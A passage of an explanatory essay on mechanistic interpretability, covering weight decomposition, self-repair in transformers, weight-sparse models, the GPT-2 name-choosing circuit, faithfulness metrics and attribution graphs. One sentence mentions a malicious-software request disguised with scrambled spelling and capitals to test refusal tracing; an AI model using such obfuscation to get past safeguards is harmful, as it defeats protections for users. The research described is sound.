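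A network could also fail this test and still have parts. If it uses the same edge detectors to recognise all ten kinds of object, any division by object will have to copy or damage them. The microprocessor would fail a similar test if someone tried to divide it by game, because every game uses the adder. Lee and colleagues tested whether a network can be divided by what it is used for, but didn't measure how strongly its parts interact.

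### Taking a language model's weights apart

Bushnaq and colleagues used training to find the parts. They studied a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained on a large public collection of text. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming vector extends in one direction and outputs a proportional amount in another. Singular value decomposition produces pieces of the same form, but Bushnaq and colleagues allow more pieces than the matrix has dimensions and choose them by their effects on the model's final output, after all the nonlinear steps.

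For each token, a second network estimates which subcomponents are needed to produce the model's output. Training favours decompositions that need few subcomponents and that leave the output unchanged when any combination of the others is partly or fully removed. Some of these combinations are random, and an adversarial search selects others to change the output as much as possible.

The phrase "in any combination" rules out two kinds of false success. If one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary under a weaker test. Someone could also invent a separate piece for every text in the data, fitted to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. This lookup table would match the model perfectly when all the other pieces were switched off, but it would contain nothing about how the model works, and the match would fail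 when some of the other pieces were switched back on.

The finished decomposition had 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which the model needed an average of 205, or about 2 per cent, for each token. Many responded to recognisable things, such as punctuation or forms of the verb "to be". The number in use also appears to depend on the model rather than the settings. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number ever active stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With two feature-based methods, the number of features rose almost in proportion to the number available. This weakens the case that every decomposition depends on the investigator's choices, although the evidence comes mainly from one small model.

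The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. "Compute recovered" is the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it predicted text as well as the decomposed model does.

| What the researchers kept | Loss (lower is better) | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The needed ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
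| The needed ones only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

A loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about four-fifths of the probability that the original gave it. Models improve slowly late in training, so even this small drop in accuracy puts the model level with one trained using much less computation. In GPT-4, replacing the activity in only one layer raised the loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that such comparisons across models are rough.

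The last two rows also show that predictions improve when random amounts of the "unneeded" subcomponents are restored, and improve further when all of them are. Their effects are weak but not negligible, like the links between the rooms in Simon's example.

Many weak effects can add up to a large one when an adversary selects among them. Suppose 10,000 pieces each push the output up or down by 0.01 at random. Together, the pushes mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1 in either direction. If an adversary removes every piece that pushes down, the roughly 5,000 left push the output up by 50. Something similar happened in the model. The researchers measured how far its predictions moved from the original's, on a scale where 0 means no change. After the adversary had spent 20 steps searching for a harmful combination of unneeded subcomponents, the figure was 0.83. It was 3.84 after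 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, by which point the predictions were useless.

Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to withstand more of this, but they don't think it should withstand everything, because a sufficiently determined adversary can exploit noise in circuits that an investigator would reasonably leave out. The degree of robustness matters for recomposition, because an investigator can combine her explanations of the model's behaviour on two texts if the pieces needed for one don't interfere with those needed for the other. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this to work across the whole model.

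### Blocks and hubs

In a preliminary analysis, the same researchers measured interactions between subcomponents directly. Two subcomponents can interact when they feed the same nonlinear neuron, because one's contribution may determine whether the neuron responds to the other. The researchers arranged these measurements in a matrix, placing subcomponents that the model tends to need together next to one another.

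In the first layer, most interactions between subcomponents were small. Many of the large ones lay in blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, as in the matrices of Simon and Ando. The rest mostly formed long stripes, produced by a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others. This pattern resembles Simon's picture of an economy, with these few subcomponents corresponding to the consumption sector. Another layer had many more large interactions, and the researchers suspect that the decomposition of that layer is faulty. They also call the measure of interaction crude, because it doesn't measure how much an interaction affects the output.

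Hubs appeared in other experiments too. The model gave a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket after the text "< u , v". When the researchers removed the last attention layer's contribution to this prediction, except for that of one subcomponent, the probability dropped only to 0.498. Removing that one too essentially destroyed the prediction. They think it sets the general level of activity that many later parts rely on. An ablation study would make it look vital to closing brackets, although it probably has no specific role in predicting them.

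The attention heads were poor units of analysis. In the attention layer that the researchers studied most closely, every query and key subcomponent had weight in several heads. So the model may well have separable parts, but dividing it by heads would split them.

One experiment tested separability by editing a model. The researchers found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon and changed its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with limited effects elsewhere. A small trained adjustment worked better and had smaller side effects when trained on 947 examples. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so the experiment shows that some functions are separable, but not how many.

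Their account is also incomplete as an explanation. Their graphs show how strongly each subcomponent influenced another on a given text, but not what each subcomponent does with the influence it receives, so nobody can calculate the model's output from them. A wiring diagram that doesn't describe the cells it connects has the same limitation.

### When later layers compensate

A small effect from ablation can be mistaken for weak interaction, because when a part that interacts strongly with others is removed, the others may compensate. In a language model, a later layer can respond to the residual stream by adding what is missing from it. Suppose an early layer contributes 6 points towards the correct word and a later layer adds 4. If an experimenter removes the early layer and the later one then adds 9, the total drops only from 10 to 9. The experimenter would conclude that the early layer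 hardly matters, although it had supplied most of the score and strongly affected the later layer's output. The two-part backup in the microprocessor example is simpler, since each part sends its signal whether or not the other is working.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described this kind of compensation in language models recalling facts. When they removed one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network at random during training and so might be expected to produce backups. They also found that the last feed-forward layers often reduce the score of the most likely word. If an ablation lowers that score, these layers reduce it by less, which would also look like compensation.

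The same study also contains evidence for near-decomposability. Removing a layer usually affected only a few of the layers after it, and McGrath and colleagues describe layers as "relatively loosely coupled". This is compatible with the finding that another layer can compensate for the removed one, because a layer with few strong links can still have one to the layer that compensates for it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work from whole layers to single attention heads. If a head adds 2 points directly to a word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has repaired the other 1.5 points. The study found this repair on ordinary text in models of different sizes and families, but it was usually partial and varied from case to case.

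It also occurred for heads in the last layer, which have no later attention or feed-forward layer to compensate for them. Part of the reason may be that a transformer rescales its final vector to a standard length before converting it into probabilities. Suppose the vector extends 4 units in the direction of the correct word, of which one head supplies 1, and 3 units in other directions. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves 0.8 in the correct word's direction. Without the head, the vector extends 3 units in each direction and its length is about 4.24, which leaves 0.71. Dividing by the original length of 5 would have left 0.6. Rescaling therefore offsets more than half of the loss, although no component has changed what it does.

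Experimenters can look for compensation among heads by removing several at once. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted text, does this in a model with eight heads per layer, replacing four, six or all eight heads with versions that attend equally to every token so far. The procedure samples only three of the 70 possible sets of four heads, so it could easily miss a particular backup.

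### Networks trained to be separable

Researchers can also try to train networks whose parts are separable, and see what they lose. The simplest separable models are not neural networks at all. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, describe a family that adds up one function for each input:

y = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

When a model's output is a sum of separate functions, an investigator can study each function alone and add them up to explain the whole model. Such models do well on tables of data, especially small ones, but badly where the meaning of one input depends on many others, as it does with pixels and words. The accuracy lost by making a model separable therefore depends on how many interactions between inputs the task contains.

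Seet and colleagues attribute some of the entanglement in modern networks to hardware. Graphics processors exchange huge amounts of data quickly, which makes dense connections practical. With slower links, designers would have to give each node more to do and let it communicate less, and Seet and colleagues argue that such "localised" networks would be easier to interpret. They compare several kinds of hardware but report no experiment of their own. The kinds they favour most, such as logic made from moving molecules, don't yet exist in practical form.

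A more capable node may also be harder to explain. Much of the difficulty in explaining the lobster's stomach circuit came from the cells themselves rather than the synapses. Seet and colleagues concede that biological neurons compute functions that human mathematics describes poorly, but they expect designers to choose simpler functions.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark gave neurons positions in space and penalised long connections during training. The networks became more modular and lost only a little performance, but the tasks were small.

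*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, in which OpenAI researchers trained transformer language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and in their sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream.

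The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could still do it when every other node was fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary, dense one that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the model could not make up for its loss.

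The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another records whether it was single or double. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Someone could plausibly have found this circuit by reading the weights, without starting from the task.

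Other circuits are less isolated. The circuit that determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two has six main channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers left out 59 minor channels, which have another 1,217 connections. In this circuit, an attention head averages over the tokens so far to calculate what share are opening brackets, and a later head tests whether the share is high enough to indicate a list within a list. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 produced by one bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did.

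A sparse network isn't necessarily nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, because its few connections may all be strong. It resembles his "empty world" more than his well-insulated rooms. But an investigator can trace a part's influence because there are few connections to check. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. It also counts the zero weights as explained, which is fair but makes the overall proportion sound more impressive than it is.

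### The price, and what it implies about ordinary networks

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But the researchers have so far had trouble going beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce models that can compete with the most capable ones.

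Some of this inefficiency probably reflects what ordinary networks gain from tangled interactions, because superposition saves space. Some of it comes from engineering, because current processors are poor at skipping zeros and the training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Nobody yet knows how much each contributes, so the inefficiency can't show that capable networks have to be entangled.

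The sparse models show that a transformer can do these tasks with small circuits that people can follow, but not that a dense transformer does them the same way. Gao and colleagues also picked three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. On harder tasks, even the sparse models spread some concepts over several nodes that also did other jobs.

The researchers tried to connect the two kinds of model with what they call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with translators that convert the activity of each into that of the other. When they changed the node for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results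 show that the dense model holds the relevant information in a form that researchers can find and alter. They are weaker evidence that it processes that information in the same steps as the sparse model, because the sparse model was trained to imitate it.

The failure on long lists is more independent evidence. The researchers predicted it from a circuit in the sparse model, and dense models of similar ability that had not trained alongside that model failed in the same way. The dense models probably average over the text too, but they could do so with hundreds of overlapping neurons that also serve other purposes and still make the same mistake.

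## Whether the known parts of a language model predict what it does

Researchers seldom use a description of a language model's parts to predict a new mistake, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. More often, they check whether the parts they have described can reproduce behaviour they have already seen. Both tests are kinds of recomposition, but the second is much easier to pass.

### Four tests of a circuit

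The parts P and Q back each other up by feeding the same signal into an OR gate. A researcher who has noticed only P proposes it as the circuit. She can test her proposal in four ways.

| Test | What she does | Result for P |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keeps the circuit and ablates the rest | Pass: P supplies the signal |
| Necessity | Ablates the circuit and keeps the rest | Fail: Q supplies the signal |
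| Completeness | Ablates the same parts in the circuit and in the whole network, then compares them | Fail: without P, the circuit stops and the network carries on |
| New inputs | Tries kinds of input she didn't use to find the circuit | Unknown until she tries |

The sufficiency test measures what researchers usually call faithfulness, and P passes it perfectly although it is only half of the mechanism. The completeness test exposes the mistake. If F is performance on the task, M the whole network, C the circuit and K any set of the circuit's parts, then the gap

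|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K. When K contains only P, the gap is as large as it can be.

Necessity is too strict a test for a mechanism with backups. A part passes a weaker test, called minimality, if removing it changes the model's behaviour once some set of other parts has also been removed. Both P and Q pass this test, while a part that never affects the behaviour fails.

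### How GPT-2 chooses a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used tests of this kind on a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence.

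The team worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence, but replaced one head's direct contribution to a later component with its contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for Mary then fell sharply, the head had been passing on something important. The main steps they found are as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads look back to the first "John" and record where the repeated name occurred.
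2. At the end of the sentence, four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) pick up this record and steer later heads away from John.
3. Three name mover heads look back at the names, attend mostly to Mary, and copy her name to the output.

The researchers also tested these descriptions by means other than ablation. To check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. In over 95 per cent of cases, the name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. When they altered the S-inhibition heads' signal, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

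A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. A token whose logit is higher by d is e^d times as probable. Over 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable. When Wang and colleagues kept only their circuit of 26 heads, the difference was 3.10, or about 22 times as probable. The circuit recovered 87 per cent of the logit difference.

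However, they ablated only attention heads and left every feed-forward layer in place. The model couldn't do the task when they removed all the feed-forward layers after the first, so the circuit is sufficient only alongside layers that nobody had described.

When the researchers removed all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads took over, another case of self-repair. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They then tested whether the circuit was complete by removing random sets of heads, and whole classes of heads, from both the circuit and the model. The gaps between the two were small. But when they chose the heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original lead, so the circuit was still missing something important.

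A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and two heads that lower the correct name's score, came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Judged by sufficiency alone, the simpler circuit was the better explanation, but removing a few random heads showed that it was incomplete.

### What the 87 per cent measures

An experimenter who ablates an attention head has to replace its output with something. Using zero removes everything the head was contributing, including constant signals that later parts rely on. Using the head's average output over similar sentences removes only what varies between those sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. All of these sentences shared the signal that some name should come next, so the ablation preserved it.

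Their circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, not why it writes a name at all. This may be why published success rates differ so much, since a model can prefer Mary to John and still rank a third word above both. Wang and colleagues found that the model preferred the correct name to the other 99.3 per cent of the time, whereas *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent.

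Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit again with different choices:

- Wang and colleagues had described a circuit made of particular connections, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the typical score rose well above 100 per cent, which means that the circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did.
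- Replacing activity with values from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing it with averages.
- Ablating heads at every word, instead of sparing the positions where the circuit uses them, also lowered the score.

Some combinations gave scores below zero, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

The circuit's score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's leads are 3 and 2. Adding up the leads first gives the circuit 5 out of 5, or 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which gave their circuit a lower score than the second.

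The example also shows that a good average can hide errors in both directions, since the circuit's total matches the model's exactly even though its result for each sentence is wrong. The average also hid wide variation in GPT-2, where the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. A score can be that high when the model's own lead is almost zero, because the percentage is calculated by dividing by that lead.

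These results leave the name movers' role fairly secure, because separate experiments showed that those heads copy names. But they undermine the claim that the 26 heads account for any fixed share of the behaviour. Miller and colleagues conclude that a list of sentences doesn't define a single best circuit unless the researcher also specifies how to ablate the rest of the model.

Miller and colleagues show that which connections seem to belong to a circuit can depend on how an experimenter disables them. They use tiny transformers that engineers had compiled from known programs. One program reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x, and one of its connections carries information about each character's position. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. Replacing its activity with activity from another input changes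 nothing, because the positions are the same in every input. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on these programs and thought that the methods made mistakes. But they had run the methods by replacing activity and compared the results with circuits defined by setting activity to zero. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of change for both, all three methods found exactly the correct circuit in both programs they tested.

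### Using the circuit to forecast a mistake

Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to make a new prediction. If the model rules out names that occur twice, a second mention of Mary should make it less likely to choose her. To test this, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the model chose a name.

| Inserted sentence | Average lead of the correct name | Model prefers the wrong name |
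|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| One that repeats John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| One that repeats Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The second row shows that an extra sentence does no harm by itself. So the researchers had correctly predicted a weakness from parts they had found using examples without the extra sentence.

The forecast was rough. Taken literally, the three steps would rule out both names, so the model should have done no better than chance. It was still right about three-quarters of the time, and the description doesn't explain how. The S-inhibition heads turned out to attend to the second "Mary" as well, which the original analysis hadn't covered. Wang and colleagues also admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit. Their experiment shows that knowing the circuit can help researchers decide where to look for failures, but they still had to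 run the model to find the failure rate.

### Replacing a model's feed-forward layers

The circuit for names covers one narrow behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka judge that such studies contribute valuable pieces but don't explain a network as a whole. To describe much more of a model at once, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to imitate a language model's feed-forward layers, using features instead of neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one. Training rewarded the second network for matching the original layers' outputs with few features active at a time.

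They then built a replacement model that used these features in place of the feed-forward layers and kept the original attention layers. If the features capture what the feed-forward layers do, the replacement model should produce the same text as the original model.

For an 18-layer model, the best replacement had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token. Its top prediction for the next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers had excluded easy prompts by choosing ones that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the replacement would probably agree more often on ordinary text. The features failed to reproduce about 11.5 per cent of the original layers' output, by the team's normalised measure of error. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model at the time, 30 million features left an error of 21.7 per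 cent.

A replacement that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to the original, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt they study. They add whatever the features failed to reproduce as an "error node" and hold the original's attention patterns fixed. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the correction guarantees this, so the match is not evidence that the description is right.

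### Tracing influence through the features

The researchers use the corrected version to draw an attribution graph, a map of how the features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. With attention fixed, the total input to a feature t is a simple sum,

input to t = Σ a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of an earlier node s, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection from s to t. Each term is one arrow in the graph. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

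One prompt gave the model the name of a fictional organization, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the first letter of its acronym, N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". In its graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for writing the matching initial, and these combine into a feature for writing "DAG". To test the graph, the researchers went back to the original model and reversed the activity of the features for each word. This weakened the corresponding initial, as the graph implied.

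These tests were fairly forgiving. The researchers usually altered several features together, checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, and reported the range of layers where the alteration worked best. In a broader comparison of feature pairs, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. A correlation of 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order.

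The same team reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even for those, the published diagrams show only part of what the model did. Anthropic cautioned that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

The largest omission from attribution graphs is attention. A graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out the step in which the model located the word that had followed "Aunt" before. An attribution graph for the sentence about Mary and John could trace the answer back to the word "Mary", but would probably miss the role of the duplicate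 token and S-inhibition heads, which act by changing where later heads attend.

The method also works poorly on unusual inputs. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Their features came from training on more ordinary text, so the method is weakest on the kind of input a safety researcher might most want explained.

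### Adding 36 and 59

The team's clearest case was arithmetic, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several paths at once to add 36 and 59. One path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Others estimate that the answer is around 92. The model combines these results to get 95.

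The way features work also explains why the model needs an intermediate step to find the last digit. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total is high enough. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair of digits that sums to 5. Let f(x) be what the first digit x contributes and g(y) what the second digit y contributes, and suppose that the feature is active when the total is above zero. To respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs

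f(1) + g(4) > 0 and f(2) + g(3) > 0

The four contributions then add up to more than zero, so at least one of f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4) must be more than zero. The feature must therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. To avoid this, the model has to first recognise particular combinations, such as 6 and 9, and then group those whose sums end in the same digit. The researchers found features of both kinds. Here, a known fact about the parts does explain part of how the model has to organise them.

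The effects of the interventions were less predictable. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the model output 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91. The researchers could predict from the graph that the last digit would change and the answer would stay about the right size, but not what the new digit would be.

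The team also mislabelled some of these features when they looked only at examples from ordinary text. A feature for "6 plus 9" is often followed by a number ending in 5, so they thought it represented any sum ending in 5. That label would fit every example they had seen but wrongly predict that the feature responds to 7 plus 8. They caught the mistake because they could test every sum, but no one can list all the inputs for a feature connected with refusing requests.

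### Why good descriptions may not add up

The earlier calculation for a network of 100 pieces applies to shorter chains too. If an answer takes 20 steps and the description of each step is right 95 per cent of the time, the account of the whole is right only about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, the figure is 82 per cent.

Both figures assume that every step has to be right and that the errors are independent. The whole description is right 95 per cent of the time if all 20 descriptions fail on the same unusual inputs, but never right if each fails on a different twentieth of the inputs. A researcher who knows only the accuracy of each description can't tell how much their errors overlap.

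Most steps in a network produce numbers, so a description can also be slightly wrong without being useless. Suppose each step multiplies any error it receives by k and adds a new error of at most ε. After n steps, the error can be as large as

ε(kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1)

or nε if k is exactly 1.

| Each step multiplies earlier errors by | Largest error after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2ε |
| 1 | 20ε |
| 1.2 | 187ε |
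| 2 | 1,048,575ε |

Equally accurate descriptions of the parts can explain one network well and be useless for another. Errors in the descriptions can also partly cancel. If 20 parts contribute equally to a total and each description is off by about 5 per cent in a random direction, the total is typically off by only about 1 per cent. But if every description is 5 per cent too low, the total is also 5 per cent too low.

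Some networks correct errors as they go. In the addition example, the paths that estimate size can be off by several units without changing the answer, because the nearest number ending in 5 is 95 for any estimate from 91 to 99. A researcher whose description of the estimate was slightly wrong would still predict the right answer, but a mistake about the last digit would make the prediction wrong.

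Ameisen and colleagues found that errors in their descriptions build up. They made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The differences grew over later layers, and the predicted size of the effects could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect this happens because the replacement holds the model's rescaling fixed, whereas in the original, rescaling at each layer would limit an overlarge effect.

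The effect of error nodes builds up in the same way. In one graph, features and words supplied about 80 per cent of the input to the important nodes, but the researchers could trace only 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt. The rest came from error nodes along the way. In another example, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long, and keeping 80 per cent at each step would leave about 60 per cent. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different prompts, but it suggests that more of the influence can be traced when paths are shorter. This was one reason for letting each feature write to many layers. When the team used a separate set of features for each layer, the average path had 3.7 steps and they could trace only 37 per cent of the influence.

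However, shortening the paths can make the explanation less accurate. The layer-by-layer version showed features for Copenhagen strengthening one another over several layers, and the version with shorter paths merged these features into one step. If the original model does strengthen them gradually, the shorter explanation gets the steps wrong.

### Rival circuits and the cost of searching

Many different explanations of the same network can get a perfect score for sufficiency. If a network has ten steps and the part that performs each step has a backup like Q, a researcher can choose one part from each pair in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. The resulting circuits are all the same size, and each reproduces the network's output. They all fail a completeness test, because the real mechanism contains all 20 parts.

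Explanations can also differ on what the parts compute. The two series circuits of an AND gate and an XOR gate, which place the gates in opposite orders, give the same output for every input. But when A is 1 and B is 0, the first gate outputs 0 if it is the AND gate and 1 if it is the XOR gate, so recording its output is enough to reject one of the explanations. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. They also argue that a network has only one ideal explanation, given by the structure it learned in training.

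Their standard helps only if the researcher knows which activity in the network corresponds to which step in her explanation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that any explanation can be made to fit any network if there is no limit on how complicated the translation between them can be. In the gates example, if the network's activity still contains A and B, a flexible translation can calculate the output of either gate from them, so it will match both circuits, whichever one the network uses. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple translations, such as reading a value along one direction, but they then have to assume that the network stores its information that way.

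Finding the right circuit can also take too long. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Even a full completeness test of the 26 heads in the circuit for names would cover 67 million sets, each on many sentences, so Wang and colleagues tested only samples. A stricter test follows every path from the input to the output. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks, a path can skip the attention layer or pass through one of 12 heads, and then skip or pass through the feed-forward layer. That makes 26 choices per block and about 10¹⁷ paths in total, not counting moves between words.

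A search can succeed even when there are too many candidates to check them all. A route planner finds the shortest way across a country without trying every road, because every stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route. Circuits with backups don't offer the same shortcut. A search that drops every part that looks useless on its own would drop both P and Q. Failing to find a problem is also weaker evidence than finding one. Wang and colleagues' random samples suggested that the circuit was complete, and only a more thorough search showed that it wasn't.

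Gauderis and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be built from a manageable number of small functions, each with only a few inputs. The theorem shows that a compact way of computing the function exists, but not that a trained network computes it that way or that anyone could find the small functions by examining the network.

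### Explanations that have to compose

Gauderis and colleagues propose a stricter goal for explanations. The descriptions of the parts should combine, according to how the parts are connected, into a description of the whole. Each description should be detailed enough to reproduce what its part does, to within a chosen tolerance. Researchers should prefer the shortest explanation that meets these conditions.

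The second condition rules out empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of a component but not enough to rebuild it. If the test covers other inputs, the condition also rules out labels that fit only the examples someone looked at. For example, the label "sum ending in 5" would fail if the rebuilt feature responded to 7 plus 8 and the original did not.

To measure length, they add the number of bits needed to describe the wiring to the number needed to describe each part. Their example is a small classifier with 64 inputs that names an animal and its colour. They count 16 bits for each box or wire in the diagram and 8 bits for each parameter.

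| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate outputs for animal and colour that share an intermediate layer | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, without the shared link to colour | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Dividing the block adds wiring but saves more on parameters. The last step removes a connection that the colour output didn't need. The shortest description also shows that the classifier does two independent things, so in this case looking for the shortest description leads to the same division as looking for nearly decomposable subsystems.

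Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a short description can still be hard to understand, as a compressed computer file is. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a third quantity, which is how difficult the parts are for a person to interpret. A new division counts as an improvement only if it reduces the first two quantities by more than it increases the third. Nobody has a good way to measure the third, so in practice Gauderis and colleagues suggest counting bits in a way that favours the kinds of parts people tend to find easy. Their guarantee that shorter explanations will be better depends on having chosen those kinds correctly.

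Their claim that accurate parts give an accurate whole holds if each rebuilt part is exactly right. If each part is only within the tolerance ε, the error in the whole depends on how much the network amplifies or shrinks errors, and after 20 steps it could be 2ε or a million ε. Gauderis and colleagues do set a separate limit on the whole model's error when they divide the model in a new way. Researchers would need to check the whole model's error again after replacing the parts with descriptions of them. The 18-layer replacement model passed that test half the time.

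So far Gauderis and colleagues have applied the method only to the toy classifier. If researchers could apply it to a trained language model, they could measure how long a faithful explanation has to be, and so test Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that it would be far too long for a person to hold in mind.
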